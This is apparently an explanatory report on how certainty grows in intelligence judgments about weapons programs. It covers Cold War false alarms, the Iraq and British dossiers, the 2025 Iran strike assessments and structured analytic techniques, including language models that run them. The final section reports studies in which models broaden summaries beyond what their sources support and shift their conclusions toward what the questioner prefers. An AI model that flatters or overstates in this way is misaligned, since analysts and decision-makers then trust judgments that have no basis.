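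Frequent false alarms could also produce the cry-wolf effect seen among airport screeners. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of a disturbing "complacency" about false alerts. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have recognized a real attack that began with stray data. The June alarms could not be used to test this, because a crew that always said "false" would have been right every time.

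### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command center for the Soviet warning satellites. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, so relations with the United States were especially tense. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) reports that the satellites detected what appeared to be one American missile, then four more in succession. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

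Petrov later said that the system had rated the reliability of the alarm as "highest". He could not infer the chance of an attack from that rating. The United States had never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so nobody could have checked how often such alarms were right.

Petrov was not certain that the alarm was false. He doubted it mainly because his training had led him to expect an attack with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also had no confirmation from telescopes or radar, although the lack of radar confirmation meant little at first. By the board's figures, the satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning of land-based American missiles, but the main warning radars only about 13. Those radars would therefore have detected nothing for roughly the first 17 minutes of a real attack, though two newer over-the-horizon radars might have detected it sooner.

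Accounts disagree about how close the alarm came to causing a war. The system automatically sent such alarms up the chain of command, and several higher command centers would have assessed this one, which casts doubt on the popular account that Petrov prevented a Soviet missile launch. Some specialists on Soviet forces argue that leaders would at most have issued a preliminary order to prepare for retaliation, and would not have launched until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. The board thought a faster response was possible, because Soviet crews had launched some missiles within three minutes of an order during exercises. Accounts also differ on the date, with one semi-official Russian account placing the episode in July.

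Petrov's judgment still mattered. If he had confirmed the alarm, his superiors would have had a human endorsement as well as the computer's warning, even though both were based on the same satellite data.

### Why the alarms were easier to reject than the score

The people who rejected the alarms could compare them with something independent of the faulty system, such as a direct sensor feed or their own idea of how an attack would begin. Students in the flight simulator experiment also had independent gauges but often followed wrong instructions. The American officers had a much stronger reason to check, and several command posts were checking at once.

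Comparing a warning with the attack an officer expects is a less reliable check than comparing it with data from an independent sensor. An attacker might begin by firing a few missiles from submarines to destroy command posts, and an officer expecting hundreds of missiles could miss the attack. Petrov's reasoning was sound for the attack he had trained for, but it could have led him to make an omission error in a different one.

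Soviet leaders had no comparable way to check VRYAN. A report that missiles are in flight proves true or false within about half an hour, but there was no date by which a score of 45 could be proved wrong. A month without an attack did not contradict the score, because the KGB assumed only that American superiority might lead to an attack. An official could dispute the weights or the data, but correcting one of 40,000 items would barely change the score.

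Many judgments in weapons intelligence are hard to check. Another photograph may show that an image model mistook a dairy for a depot, but if a language model combined hundreds of reports into a 45% chance that a country was secretly making nerve agent, a photograph probably wouldn't settle whether that figure was too high.

These cases are a small, selected sample. Governments kept many incidents secret, and the public did not learn of another American false alert, on May 28, 1980, until 2012. NORAD kept no records of false data caused by computer faults before June 1980, though its spokesmen thought such errors occurred two or three times a year. The known alarms are also ones that people rejected, since a false alarm that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. They therefore cannot show how often people would reject a false warning. Cases like VRYAN may also be underrepresented,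 because a leader who gradually grew more fearful from reading monthly scores would leave little evidence of the cause.

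## How does a judgment gain certainty on its way to a decision?

Leaders rarely read the full analysis behind a judgment. They read summaries, hear briefings and approve speeches, and whoever writes each of these decides which doubts to keep. Investigators have traced this most fully for Iraq, where they could compare secret documents with public ones. Software played no known part in that case, so it shows how caveats disappear when people do all the writing.

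### The public version of the Iraq estimate

On October 4, 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war, the CIA published a white paper on Iraq's weapons programs. The agencies had completed their classified estimate three days earlier. The two documents had almost the same key judgments, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the white paper lacked many of the classified estimate's qualifications.

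| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological program | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Concealment | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts | "Baghdad hides large portions" of them |
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 metric tons | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
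| Drones | Probably for biological attack, though the Air Force thinks mainly for reconnaissance | Most analysts think probably for biological attack |

Losing "we judge" probably mattered least, because the phrase is so vague. The words "little specific information" were a greater loss because they warned readers that the agencies had mostly inferred the size of the stockpile.

The white paper also concealed who disagreed. The classified estimate named the Energy Department as the agency that doubted the aluminum tubes were for centrifuges, but the public version attributed the doubt to "some" specialists. Officials explained that they never revealed disputes between agencies in public papers, because Iraq could learn which cover story Americans would believe. That risk was real, but leaving out the department's name kept Congress and the public unaware that the government's nuclear experts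 were among the doubters.

The drafter removed "we" for a more trivial reason. The intelligence officer in charge did not know whose name the paper would carry, so he told the drafter to avoid the first person. He called this a matter of style and thought the heading "key judgments" showed that the statements under it were assessments. A 1998 white paper on Iraq had used "we" only once, but it conveyed doubt with words such as "apparently" and "probably".

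Some changes made the public version more cautious, such as calling the tubes a matter "of significant concern" where the estimate had cited "compelling evidence". Other changes made it more alarming. The drafters added that Iraq might use biological weapons against the US homeland, and left out a judgment that Baghdad seemed, for now, to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute that compared the two texts, concluded that the intelligence agencies had themselves misrepresented the intelligence.

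Certainty had also grown within the classified estimate. A CIA biological weapons analyst told Senate staff that the opening claim, that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons, should have begun with "we assess" to match the body of the text. A State Department analyst worried about such mismatches because many readers never get past the key judgments. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, notes that some later documents omitted the State Department's dissent on Iraq's alleged search for uranium.

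### The president's daily briefs

The President's Daily Brief is a set of short articles that the president receives each morning. The WMD Commission read a selection of the articles on Iraq and found that they left little room for nuance and their headlines left none. Some headlines were more alarming than the articles beneath them. Some articles also used information from a known fabricator months after the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had warned other agencies about him.

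Repetition made the evidence look stronger. The commission found that the briefs "left an impression of many corroborating reports" when there were very few sources (UPI, 2005). Policymakers' questions about an article could add to this impression because the agencies often circulated the answers in the same format. One official's curiosity could thus produce a series of articles that made the subject look more important to everyone else. An image model could create the same impression faster by issuing ten alerts about the same fence after ten satellite passes.

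In November 2005 the White House responded to a suggestion that President Bush had seen better intelligence than Congress by citing the commission's view that the briefs were "more alarmist" and "less nuanced" than the estimate (White House, 2005). This was a fair reply, but it also meant that the president had been reading the version with fewer caveats. The commission thought that policymakers used to such briefs might have read the estimate's confidence levels as higher than its drafters intended.

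The briefs may have influenced other officials less. Charles Robb, the commission's co-chair, said that senior officials read them mainly to find out what would occupy the president that day. In 2006, the CIA replaced a related product, its daily brief for senior executives, partly in response to the commission, according to The Intercept's *Goodbye SEIB, Hello WIRe* (2019).

### Powell's speech to the United Nations

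On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that "solid sources" supported every statement he was making. Two officials who worked on the speech said he had wanted only corroborated intelligence in it. State Department analysts marked 38 items in a draft as weak or unsubstantiated, and his team removed or corrected 28. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence still concluded that much of what the CIA had supplied or cleared for the speech was overstated, misleading or wrong.

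Powell's account of al-Musayyib, a suspected chemical weapons depot, shows how the wording became more certain during drafting. The CIA told the speechwriters that there was evidence of "movement activity" there as early as 1999. The speechwriters turned this into a claim that Iraq had used the site for "at least three years to transship chemical weapons", but the intelligence showed possible chemical shipments only in the spring of 2002.

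Iraq had also leveled the ground at the depot. An imagery report called this "a common fire abatement measure" that could also hide traces of chemical weapons. Powell mentioned only the possible concealment and presented it as Iraq's purpose.

In other cases, someone in the government knew of a problem but Powell did not. He showed a satellite image of trucks at a vaccine institute and said such a convoy was almost never seen there. Several analysts at the imagery agency thought the activity was routine. One had told his supervisors this informally, but the agency had no procedure for reviewing such disagreements. He was surprised to hear the claim in the speech.

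The day before the speech, a Pentagon employee working at the CIA sent an email questioning all four human sources for Iraq's alleged mobile biological laboratories. He was the only American intelligence official who had met Curveball, the main source, before the war. His superior thought the CIA's analysts already knew of these concerns and did not remember taking them further.

One of the other three sources was the fabricator the DIA had warned about. A defense official who knew about the warning attended two meetings on the speech, but the draft did not identify the service that had provided the source. The official therefore did not recognize the source, and the warning did not stop the claim.

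### The British dossier

Britain's government published its own dossier on September 24, 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which prepares assessments for ministers, took responsibility for the text. Lord Butler's official review in 2004 compared the dossier with the committee's secret papers.

In March 2002 the JIC called intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy", and on September 9 it wrote that intelligence "remains limited". The dossier said that intelligence could not reveal "everything" but gave "a fuller picture" of Iraq's plans and capabilities. The nuclear judgment changed in a similar way. The JIC had judged that Iraq was pursuing a weapon "although there is very little intelligence", while the dossier stated that Iraq "continues to work on developing nuclear weapons".

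A claim about timing also lost its uncertainty in the dossier. The JIC had written that chemical and biological munitions "could be with military units" and ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes. The dossier stated as fact that Iraq's forces "are able to deploy" such weapons no more than 45 minutes after deciding to use them.

The Butler Review found that the dossier's judgments went to the outer limits of the intelligence, but not beyond them. It considered the dossier's lack of warnings a serious weakness. The key judgments in the secret papers also omitted the warnings, but experienced readers would have found them in the body of the text, which the public could not see. The dossier also said that the government had to withhold details to protect its sources, which may have led readers to imagine firmer evidence. Prime Minister Tony Blair then described the intelligence picture to Parliament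 as "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

Ministers wanted the committee's name on the dossier because it made the text look objective. An official could use a model score the same way, by presenting it as the finding of a machine with no stake in the policy.

### Damage to Iran's nuclear sites

A confidence label can also be the only part of a judgment that everyone repeats. US forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22, 2025, and within hours President Trump announced that Iran's main enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated". Two days later, news organizations reported on a leaked DIA assessment that the strikes had set the program back only a few months.

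The DIA publicly described the assessment as preliminary and low-confidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used that label to dismiss it. He told reporters that the DIA had acknowledged gaps in its information and had not coordinated the assessment with other agencies.

Those were good reasons to treat "a few months" as provisional, but not to conclude that the damage was severe. The president's claim had even less evidence behind it, because he made it before analysts could have studied the results. Critics of the strikes could make the opposite mistake by quoting "a few months" without the label.

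Better evidence could have justified setting the DIA's assessment aside. CIA director John Ratcliffe said on June 25 that a historically reliable source had indicated that several key facilities would take years to rebuild. He gave no confidence level, and the public could not check the source. A week later, a Pentagon spokesman estimated that the strikes had set the program back one to two years. That is much longer than a few months, but most people would understand "obliterated" to mean something more severe.

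The two sides were also partly answering different questions. A country can lose its enrichment plants and keep the uranium it has already enriched. In August 2026, after a new campaign of strikes, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that key sites were badly damaged, but experts warned that Iran might still have enough 60%-enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. The plants could therefore be "set back by years" without adding years to the time Iran would need to make its first bomb.

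No public dispute over a confidence label seems to have followed in 2026, although the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) gives preventing an Iranian bomb as one aim of the US campaign that began on February 28. The public still learns of many assessments second-hand. In July, current and former officials described one to The Washington Post, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). Readers of such an account depend on the officials to pass on any doubts about the assessment.

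### From a model score to a headline

The same steps could make a model's output look far more certain than it is. The table continues the invented case of the four buildings that an image model scored at 0.87.

| Stage | Text | What the next reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Image model | "Possible chemical weapons storage", 0.87 | How rare such depots are in this country |
| Alert list | "Possible chemical weapons storage: HIGH" | The score itself |
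| Imagery report | "High-confidence detection of possible chemical weapons storage" | That the confidence is the model's |
| Assessment | "We have high confidence that imagery shows a chemical weapons depot" | That a model chose the label |
| Daily brief | "Neighbor Storing Chemical Weapons at Industrial Complex" | Any doubt at all |

If only 1% of the country's candidate sites are depots and nobody adds other evidence, the chance that these buildings are a depot stays at about 6% in every row. No writer invented anything, and each could defend their change as a reasonable shortening of the previous text.

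The third step does the most damage. "High" began as the name of a range of scores, perhaps everything above 0.8, but the all-source analyst could easily read "high confidence" as a level of analytic confidence. To correct the mistake, a later editor would need the original score and the prevalence of depots, and neither appears in the text.

### How senior British officials responded to AI

The best public evidence on how senior officials react to AI-derived intelligence is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials, and on a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a simulated threat to an election using the invented outputs of a machine learning classifier. The British government's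 Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the study.

The officials scrutinized the AI's findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what caused them. They were willing to start an investigation based on its findings, but not to take high-stakes action on those findings alone. They also wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret.

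These are sensible instincts, but they would be hard to apply to a weapons site. "Trucks arrived at the depot" describes an event, while "Iraq is moving chemical weapons" explains it. An image model's label can combine the two. "Possible chemical weapons storage" looks like a detection, although the purpose of the buildings is an inference. Corroboration can also be false. Powell insisted on it too, but one of the sources who seemed to support Curveball was a fabricator.

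The exercise provides some evidence that senior officials do not automatically defer to AI. But there were only 16 of them, they knew researchers were watching, and the subject was an election. They also knew that the intelligence came from AI, which an adviser reading the last row of the table would not know.

Readers might learn little about AI's role. Most participants in the research thought finished assessments would usually need to say only that analysts had used AI, and they expected the analysts to account for its limitations. Hughes and colleagues propose reducing the technical details in stages. Analysts would first condense error rates and information about training data into two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. They would then combine these into one "statistical confidence" rating, which would help them choose the words for likelihood and analytic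 confidence in the final assessment.

There is a good case for simplifying error rates, because busy ministers cannot interpret a page of them. One participant said that a report had "gone wrong" if it required any skill from its reader. But simplifying would be safe only if analysts corrected for prevalence before they condensed the figures. Otherwise, a depot detector could earn a high rating for accuracy and consistency even if most of its alerts were false because depots were rare.

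### Summaries written by language models

A language model can shorten a text in seconds, so it could remove caveats at every stage of the process. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, tested for a similar problem with scientific papers. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to find conclusions broader than the originals supported. For example, a study might report that a treatment "was effective" for its participants, and the summary might state that it "is effective".

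Most of the models overgeneralized, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The models overgeneralized more when asked to avoid inaccuracies than when simply asked for a summary.

The odds of containing a broad generalization were also nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for human-written ones. The difference in likelihood is smaller. For example, if 10% of the human summaries had overgeneralized, about 35% of the models' summaries would have.

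A summary could broaden an intelligence judgment in the same way. "Analysts saw possible chemical shipments at one depot in the spring" could become "the country is moving chemical weapons". But Peters and Chin-Yee did not test intelligence reports, or whether models preserve phrases such as "with low confidence". The systems they tested are much older than those of late 2026, but later systems may not be better, since the newer models in their study tended to do worse than the older ones.

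Software might also help to preserve caveats. *What AI Can – and Can't – Do for US Intelligence*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece on the Iraq war, argues that AI tools could track how analysts' thinking changes and expose the kind of layering that inflated the Iraq judgments. A program that compared each draft with its sources could have detected that the white paper left out the phrase "little specific information". It could not have found the imagery analyst's doubts about the trucks if he had mentioned them only in conversation.

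### Do leaders choose the certainty they want?

Leaders may want certainty and either remove caveats themselves or reward people who leave them out. The explanation above assumes instead that caveats disappear through haste, compression and poor communication.

There is evidence of this for Iraq. The National Security Archive points out that a draft of the white paper existed in July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate it supposedly summarized. It argues that the campaign for war came first and that the analysis conformed to it. Leaders also made stronger claims than the white paper did. On October 7, 2002, President Bush spoke of "clear evidence of peril" and warned that the final proof could be a "mushroom cloud". *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report*, from Wyden's Senate office, contrasts this with the white paper's weaker claim about Iraq's nuclear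 program. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that in 2008 the Senate committee found that several of the administration's specific claims about Iraq's weapons were not supported by the intelligence available when they were made.

An early draft shows that officials wanted a public case, but it does not show that they dictated the analysis. CIA analysts had misjudged the tubes by April 2001, well before the public campaign. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments, and an intelligence officer, not a politician, took "we" out of the white paper. Powell is the clearest counterexample to the idea that officials dictated the analysis, because he tried to remove weak claims and the agencies still gave him false ones.

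The case that leaders chose to be certain is stronger for Iran, because Trump announced the result before the DIA had assessed it. In August 2025 Hegseth fired the DIA's director, Jeffrey Kruse, without a detailed public explanation. Curlee argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching intelligence officers to stay silent. If so, some officers will never write down their doubts, and comparing drafts will not reveal them.

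The two explanations can also work together. A hurried summary gives a leader a sentence to quote without its caveats, and a summarizer who knows what the leader prefers can guess which caveats to leave out without anyone objecting. Software would not remove the leader's influence, because an official who could consult several models could choose the one whose answer suited the policy.

### Has an algorithm's output carried a judgment on a weapons program?

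There appears to be no public case in which a model's output passed through finished intelligence and determined what leaders believed about a nuclear, biological or chemical weapons program. The closest historical parallel is the KGB's computer model, which scored national power rather than weapons programs. The CIA has not revealed the subject of its first AI-generated report.

In its report of May 31, 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency based its accusations against Iran on grounds that included uranium particles inspectors had found at undeclared sites and Iran's failure to explain them credibly. Some commentators claimed that year that the accusations came from software made by Palantir, an American data company. Software may have helped inspectors organize their information, but there is no public evidence that an algorithm produced the finding.

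The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. Governments classify the documents that would reveal one, and if analysts left out the model's role along with the other caveats, even the officials who acted on the judgment might not know that a model had contributed to it.

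## Do structured analytic techniques reduce overconfidence?

Telling a leader about an analyst's doubts helps only if the analyst has the right doubts. Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step methods meant to expose assumptions and test alternative explanations. US agencies adopted them widely after the Iraq intelligence failure, partly to keep analysts from being more confident than their evidence justified. Experiments have found little evidence that the best-known technique makes judgments more accurate, and applying simple arithmetic to analysts' probability estimates improved accuracy more. Language models can now run the techniques quickly, but it is unclear whether that improves analysis or only makes it look more thorough.

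### Why the techniques spread

Structured analytic techniques mainly target confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and explain away the rest. The CIA's dismissal of Iraq's explanation for the aluminum tubes as a cover story became a popular example. A 2004 reform law required US agencies to use structured techniques. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a review for the research organization RAND, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency was training all its new analysts in four of them. But in a survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, one in three said they never used the techniques, and many analysts told RAND that the techniques took too long.

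In a key assumptions check, analysts list what they are taking for granted and question each item. For the tubes, one item would have been "we know the dimensions of every rocket Iraq makes". This was false, as the Army's rocket specialists could have discovered by trying to write the dimensions down.

In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to argue against the majority view. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which this did not necessarily make people reexamine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in their preferred view. Perhaps hearing an objection makes people feel they have tested their view. Even sincere dissent can fail to persuade, as the Energy Department's did in the dispute over the tubes.

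### A matrix for the aluminum tubes

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses to make analysts look for evidence against each explanation. They first list every plausible hypothesis and the relevant evidence. They then draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. They fill in one row at a time, rating how well the item fits each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

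Analysts next remove rows that don't help distinguish the hypotheses and add up only the negative ratings. They treat the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely. Finally, they check whether the result depends on a few doubtful ratings and list future observations that would change their minds.

The matrix below applies the method to the tubes. The ratings are illustrative and benefit from hindsight.

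| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The alloy is strong enough for either use | +1 | +1 |
| Iraq bought through middlemen | +1 | +1 |
| The dimensions exactly match an Iraqi rocket and only partly match known rotors | −2 | +2 |
| The tolerances are tighter than rockets need but looser than rotors need | −1 | −1 |
| Iraq was also seeking magnets and balancing machines | +2 | 0 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−1** |

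The rocket hypothesis comes out ahead. An analyst who counted only supporting evidence would have found a tie, at four points each. Half of those points come from the alloy and the middlemen, which fit both hypotheses equally well.

Evidence that fits both hypotheses should count for little, however suspicious it looks. If Iraq would have used middlemen for 90% of centrifuge purchases and 90% of rocket purchases, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so learning about the middlemen doesn't change them. The alloy row can be removed for the same reason, and so can the tolerances row, which counts equally against both hypotheses. Removing all three rows makes the totals −2 and 0 and leaves the gap between the hypotheses unchanged.

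The scoring rule also ignores the magnets and balancing machines, because that row has no negative rating. This is a flaw in the method. If a country building centrifuges is three times as likely to seek such equipment as one that isn't, the row should triple the odds of centrifuges.

The method also does not define the difference between −1 and −2. Suppose five items count mildly against the first hypothesis, for a total of −5, and three somewhat stronger items count against the second. An analyst who rates the stronger items −2 each gets −6 and prefers the first hypothesis. A colleague who agrees about the evidence but saves −2 for near-impossibilities rates them −1 each, gets −3 and prefers the second.

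### Bad rows and repeated rows

The matrix can be no better than the beliefs analysts put into it. If they had filled it in using what the CIA and the Army's rocket specialists believed about the dimensions in 2002, the third row would have been +2 and −2, and the centrifuge hypothesis would have won by −1 to −3. The analysts would have made the same mistake, and it would have looked more rigorous.

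Repeated evidence is harder to spot. Suppose a modern analyst adds a row for a program that sorts purchase orders and has labeled this one "probable nuclear procurement". The analyst rates the label +2 for centrifuges and −2 for rockets, which lowers rockets to −3, level with centrifuges. Another agency then reports that the order looks nuclear. The analyst adds another row with the same ratings, and rockets fall to −5.

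If the other agency relied on the same program, the analyst has counted one output twice and reversed the original result. Rating one row at a time makes such connections easy to miss, because each row looks reasonable by itself. The analyst can correct this by recording where every item came from and merging rows that share an origin, but only if the second agency has disclosed that it used the program.

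### The test on British analysts

Intelligence agencies promoted the method for years with hardly any evidence that it worked. Artner and colleagues found in 2014 that no agency they spoke to routinely measured how structured techniques affected its work. The few earlier experiments were small or had mixed results. In one from 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one trial but had little effect in another.

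Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran a more thorough test in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use Heuer's method or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language, and which of those traits the man had. By Bayes' rule, the man had a 46% chance of belonging to the most likely tribe.

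| What analysts did | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each trait distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently to the evidence | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
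| Reached a conclusion that matched their own ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The smaller totals exclude analysts whose written work did not settle the question. The method encouraged some good habits, such as considering which traits were informative, but did not help analysts find the right answer. Only five of the 25 followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. The results therefore show how the method performs when real analysts use it after half a day's training, and analysts who followed its rules strictly might do better or worse.

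The neglect of population shares is the most worrying result for weapons intelligence. Heuer's matrix has no standard place for prevalence, so an analyst assessing a depot detector's alert could fill in every cell without considering that only 1% of the country's candidate sites are depots.

The experiment could not test whether the method helps analysts think of more hypotheses, which is one of its main attractions. Analysts who have settled on a weapons depot may never think of a fertilizer store, and the method requires them to list alternatives. This exercise named the four tribes, so nearly everyone in both groups considered all of them. The participants were also fairly new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience. Dhami and colleagues reply that the method should have more difficulty with real problems, where evidence is missing or misleading. That is plausible for weighing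 evidence, but not when analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves.

Other experiments have also been discouraging. Paul Lehner and colleagues studied 24 people and found that the method reduced confirmation bias only in those with no analytic experience, partly because the experienced ones had less of it to begin with. In 2019 Martha Whitesmith gave people an intelligence scenario and found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order of the evidence. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel used evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. People who used the method gave no more coherent probabilities than people who used no technique.

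### Correcting and averaging probabilities

After choosing a tribe, the 50 British analysts also gave each of the four tribes a probability. These should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% among analysts who had used Heuer's method and 154% among the others. The average estimate was 26 percentage points from the correct figure with the method and 21 points without it. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, so the results are only weak evidence that the method does harm.

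The researchers then corrected the figures without asking the analysts to think again. If an analyst had answered 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, the researchers took five points off each. Across both groups, this kind of correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and averaging those of only three analysts gave most of that improvement.

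These gains look smaller beside two rules that need no analysis. Someone who answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by an average of 13.5 points, which is better than the typical corrected analyst. Someone who used the tribes' shares of the population would have been off by 9.5, almost matching the average of all 50 people, but would have ranked the wrong tribe first. Averaging more analysts' answers steadily improved the ranking of the four tribes, while averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts had some real knowledge.

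An agency could apply both corrections to questions about weapons with little effort. It could ask three analysts separately for the chances that a site is a chemical depot, a fertilizer store or something else, adjust each analyst's answers to add up to 100%, and average the results. But averaging would not remove a mistake that all three took from the same image model's label.

### Could the techniques cause other errors?

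Heuer's method is based on the idea that breaking a judgment into small steps makes it more reliable. In 2018 Welton Chang and colleagues warned that structured techniques could instead make assessments less consistent, because each step requires another subjective rating that can vary for no good reason. The British results fit this warning, since only one of the 25 analysts who used the method rated the evidence consistently.

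Chang and Philip Tetlock argued in 2016 that a technique designed to counter one bias can push people too far the other way. For example, it could turn overconfidence into the kind of underconfidence found in the Canadian forecasts on the Middle East.

The method also does not directly show how certain an analyst should be. Its totals only rank the hypotheses, so −3 against −1 does not mean that rockets are three times as likely, or that their chance is 75%. The analyst still has to turn the ranking into a likelihood, and completing the matrix could easily make them feel more certain than before.

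### The case for visible reasoning

Defenders of the techniques reply that improving accuracy is not the only reason to use them. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that when analysts leave an auditable record, reviewers can use it to improve both the analysts and their agency's procedures. This argument is strong in the case of the tubes. If the CIA had circulated a matrix stating that the tubes' dimensions matched no known rocket, the Energy Department could have corrected that entry by citing the Nasser 81 rocket.

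But a written record helps only if it shows the analyst's real reasoning. Nine of the 25 British analysts who used the method reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices. An attentive reviewer could have noticed the mismatch and asked about it, which supports the defenders, but one who checked only that a matrix existed would have been falsely reassured.

RAND's review of finished intelligence offers mixed support for structured techniques. Artner and colleagues examined a small sample of papers from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. The minority that used structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the others, but even in these papers, key assumptions and the logic behind the techniques were sometimes unclear. The techniques may not have caused the breadth, since analysts may choose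 them for broader questions. The comparison also didn't measure whether the papers were right.

Group work has not clearly helped either. In an experiment with nine groups of three students using a shared version of Heuer's method, confirmation bias persisted in every group and was stronger in those whose members began with similar beliefs. A reviewer who already agrees with the analyst may therefore gain little from seeing the matrix.

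### Language models that run the techniques

Software could remove the most common objection to these techniques, that they take too much time. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief claims that AI tools can now test competing hypotheses "at scale". In *LLM SATs FTW*, a talk to security professionals, Roberts (2025) made a similar case for using language models to carry out techniques that analysts should use but often can't.

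A model may fill in the cells more consistently than a tired person would. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) used propositions about an aircraft that might have been an attacker or an airliner. It compared an expert's ratings of how well the propositions fitted together with the median of repeated ratings by ChatGPT 4, and concluded that the model did better. That is one case and one expert, but this kind of consistency is what the British analysts lacked.

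The largest recent test concerns an earlier step, generating hypotheses. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 988 cases from science, finance, computing and accident investigation, with the experts' conclusions removed. Each model proposed hypotheses first directly and then with a library of 12 structured techniques, including Heuer's. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into ratings.

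The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six. The changes ranged from a gain of 88 points to a loss of almost 60, on a scale where about 345 points separated the best and worst entries. The median change was a gain of about 6 points. The results were better for accident investigation, where 12 of the 15 models improved. This is probably the closest subject to weapons intelligence, because investigators also must explain an event from incomplete evidence.

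In some cases, models generated several plausible explanations while working through the techniques but left most out of the final answer. An analyst who read only that answer would not know that a fertilizer store had been among the explanations. The ratings also measured how well grounded, varied and useful the hypotheses were, not whether the models could identify the true one or give an appropriate level of confidence. Since the study, developers have released stronger models than the ones it tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

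### An independent check or a more persuasive document?

Language models may be best at the parts of an assessment that make it convincing. John Borek and Seth Marcotte graded Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against the US tradecraft standards. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models did best on analyzing alternatives, explaining relevance and arguing clearly. They had trouble describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions and judgments. A matrix made by such a model could look complete but mix facts, such as an image of a fence, with guesses, such as what the fence was for.

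A model may also adjust its conclusion to suit the person asking. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that the most accurate under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push toward another conclusion. An analyst who asks a model to "test our judgment that these are centrifuges" has already indicated the preferred answer. Choosing the model with the best accuracy scores would not prevent this and might make it worse.

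The risk grows when the same model drafts and checks an assessment. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of software faults in heavy vehicles, notes that language models can favor their own outputs and therefore reports the ratings of its two model judges separately from those of human experts. If a model drafts a judgment that four buildings are a depot, a matrix from the same model could make a reader more confident without adding evidence.

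Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, warns that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses and can steer analysts toward mainstream interpretations. She recommends using several models rather than one, along with devil's advocacy and structured techniques that keep human thinking at the center. Having a model carry out the structured technique would defeat the aim of keeping human thinking at the center.

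Some tools leave more of the work to the analyst. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a program in which an analyst writes two competing five-year judgments and then evaluates both against a collection of documents. The program displays the claims and the links between them so the analyst can trace an argument back through its parts. Its designers evaluated it with worked scenarios and expert feedback, which can show whether the tool seems useful but not whether it makes judgments more accurate.

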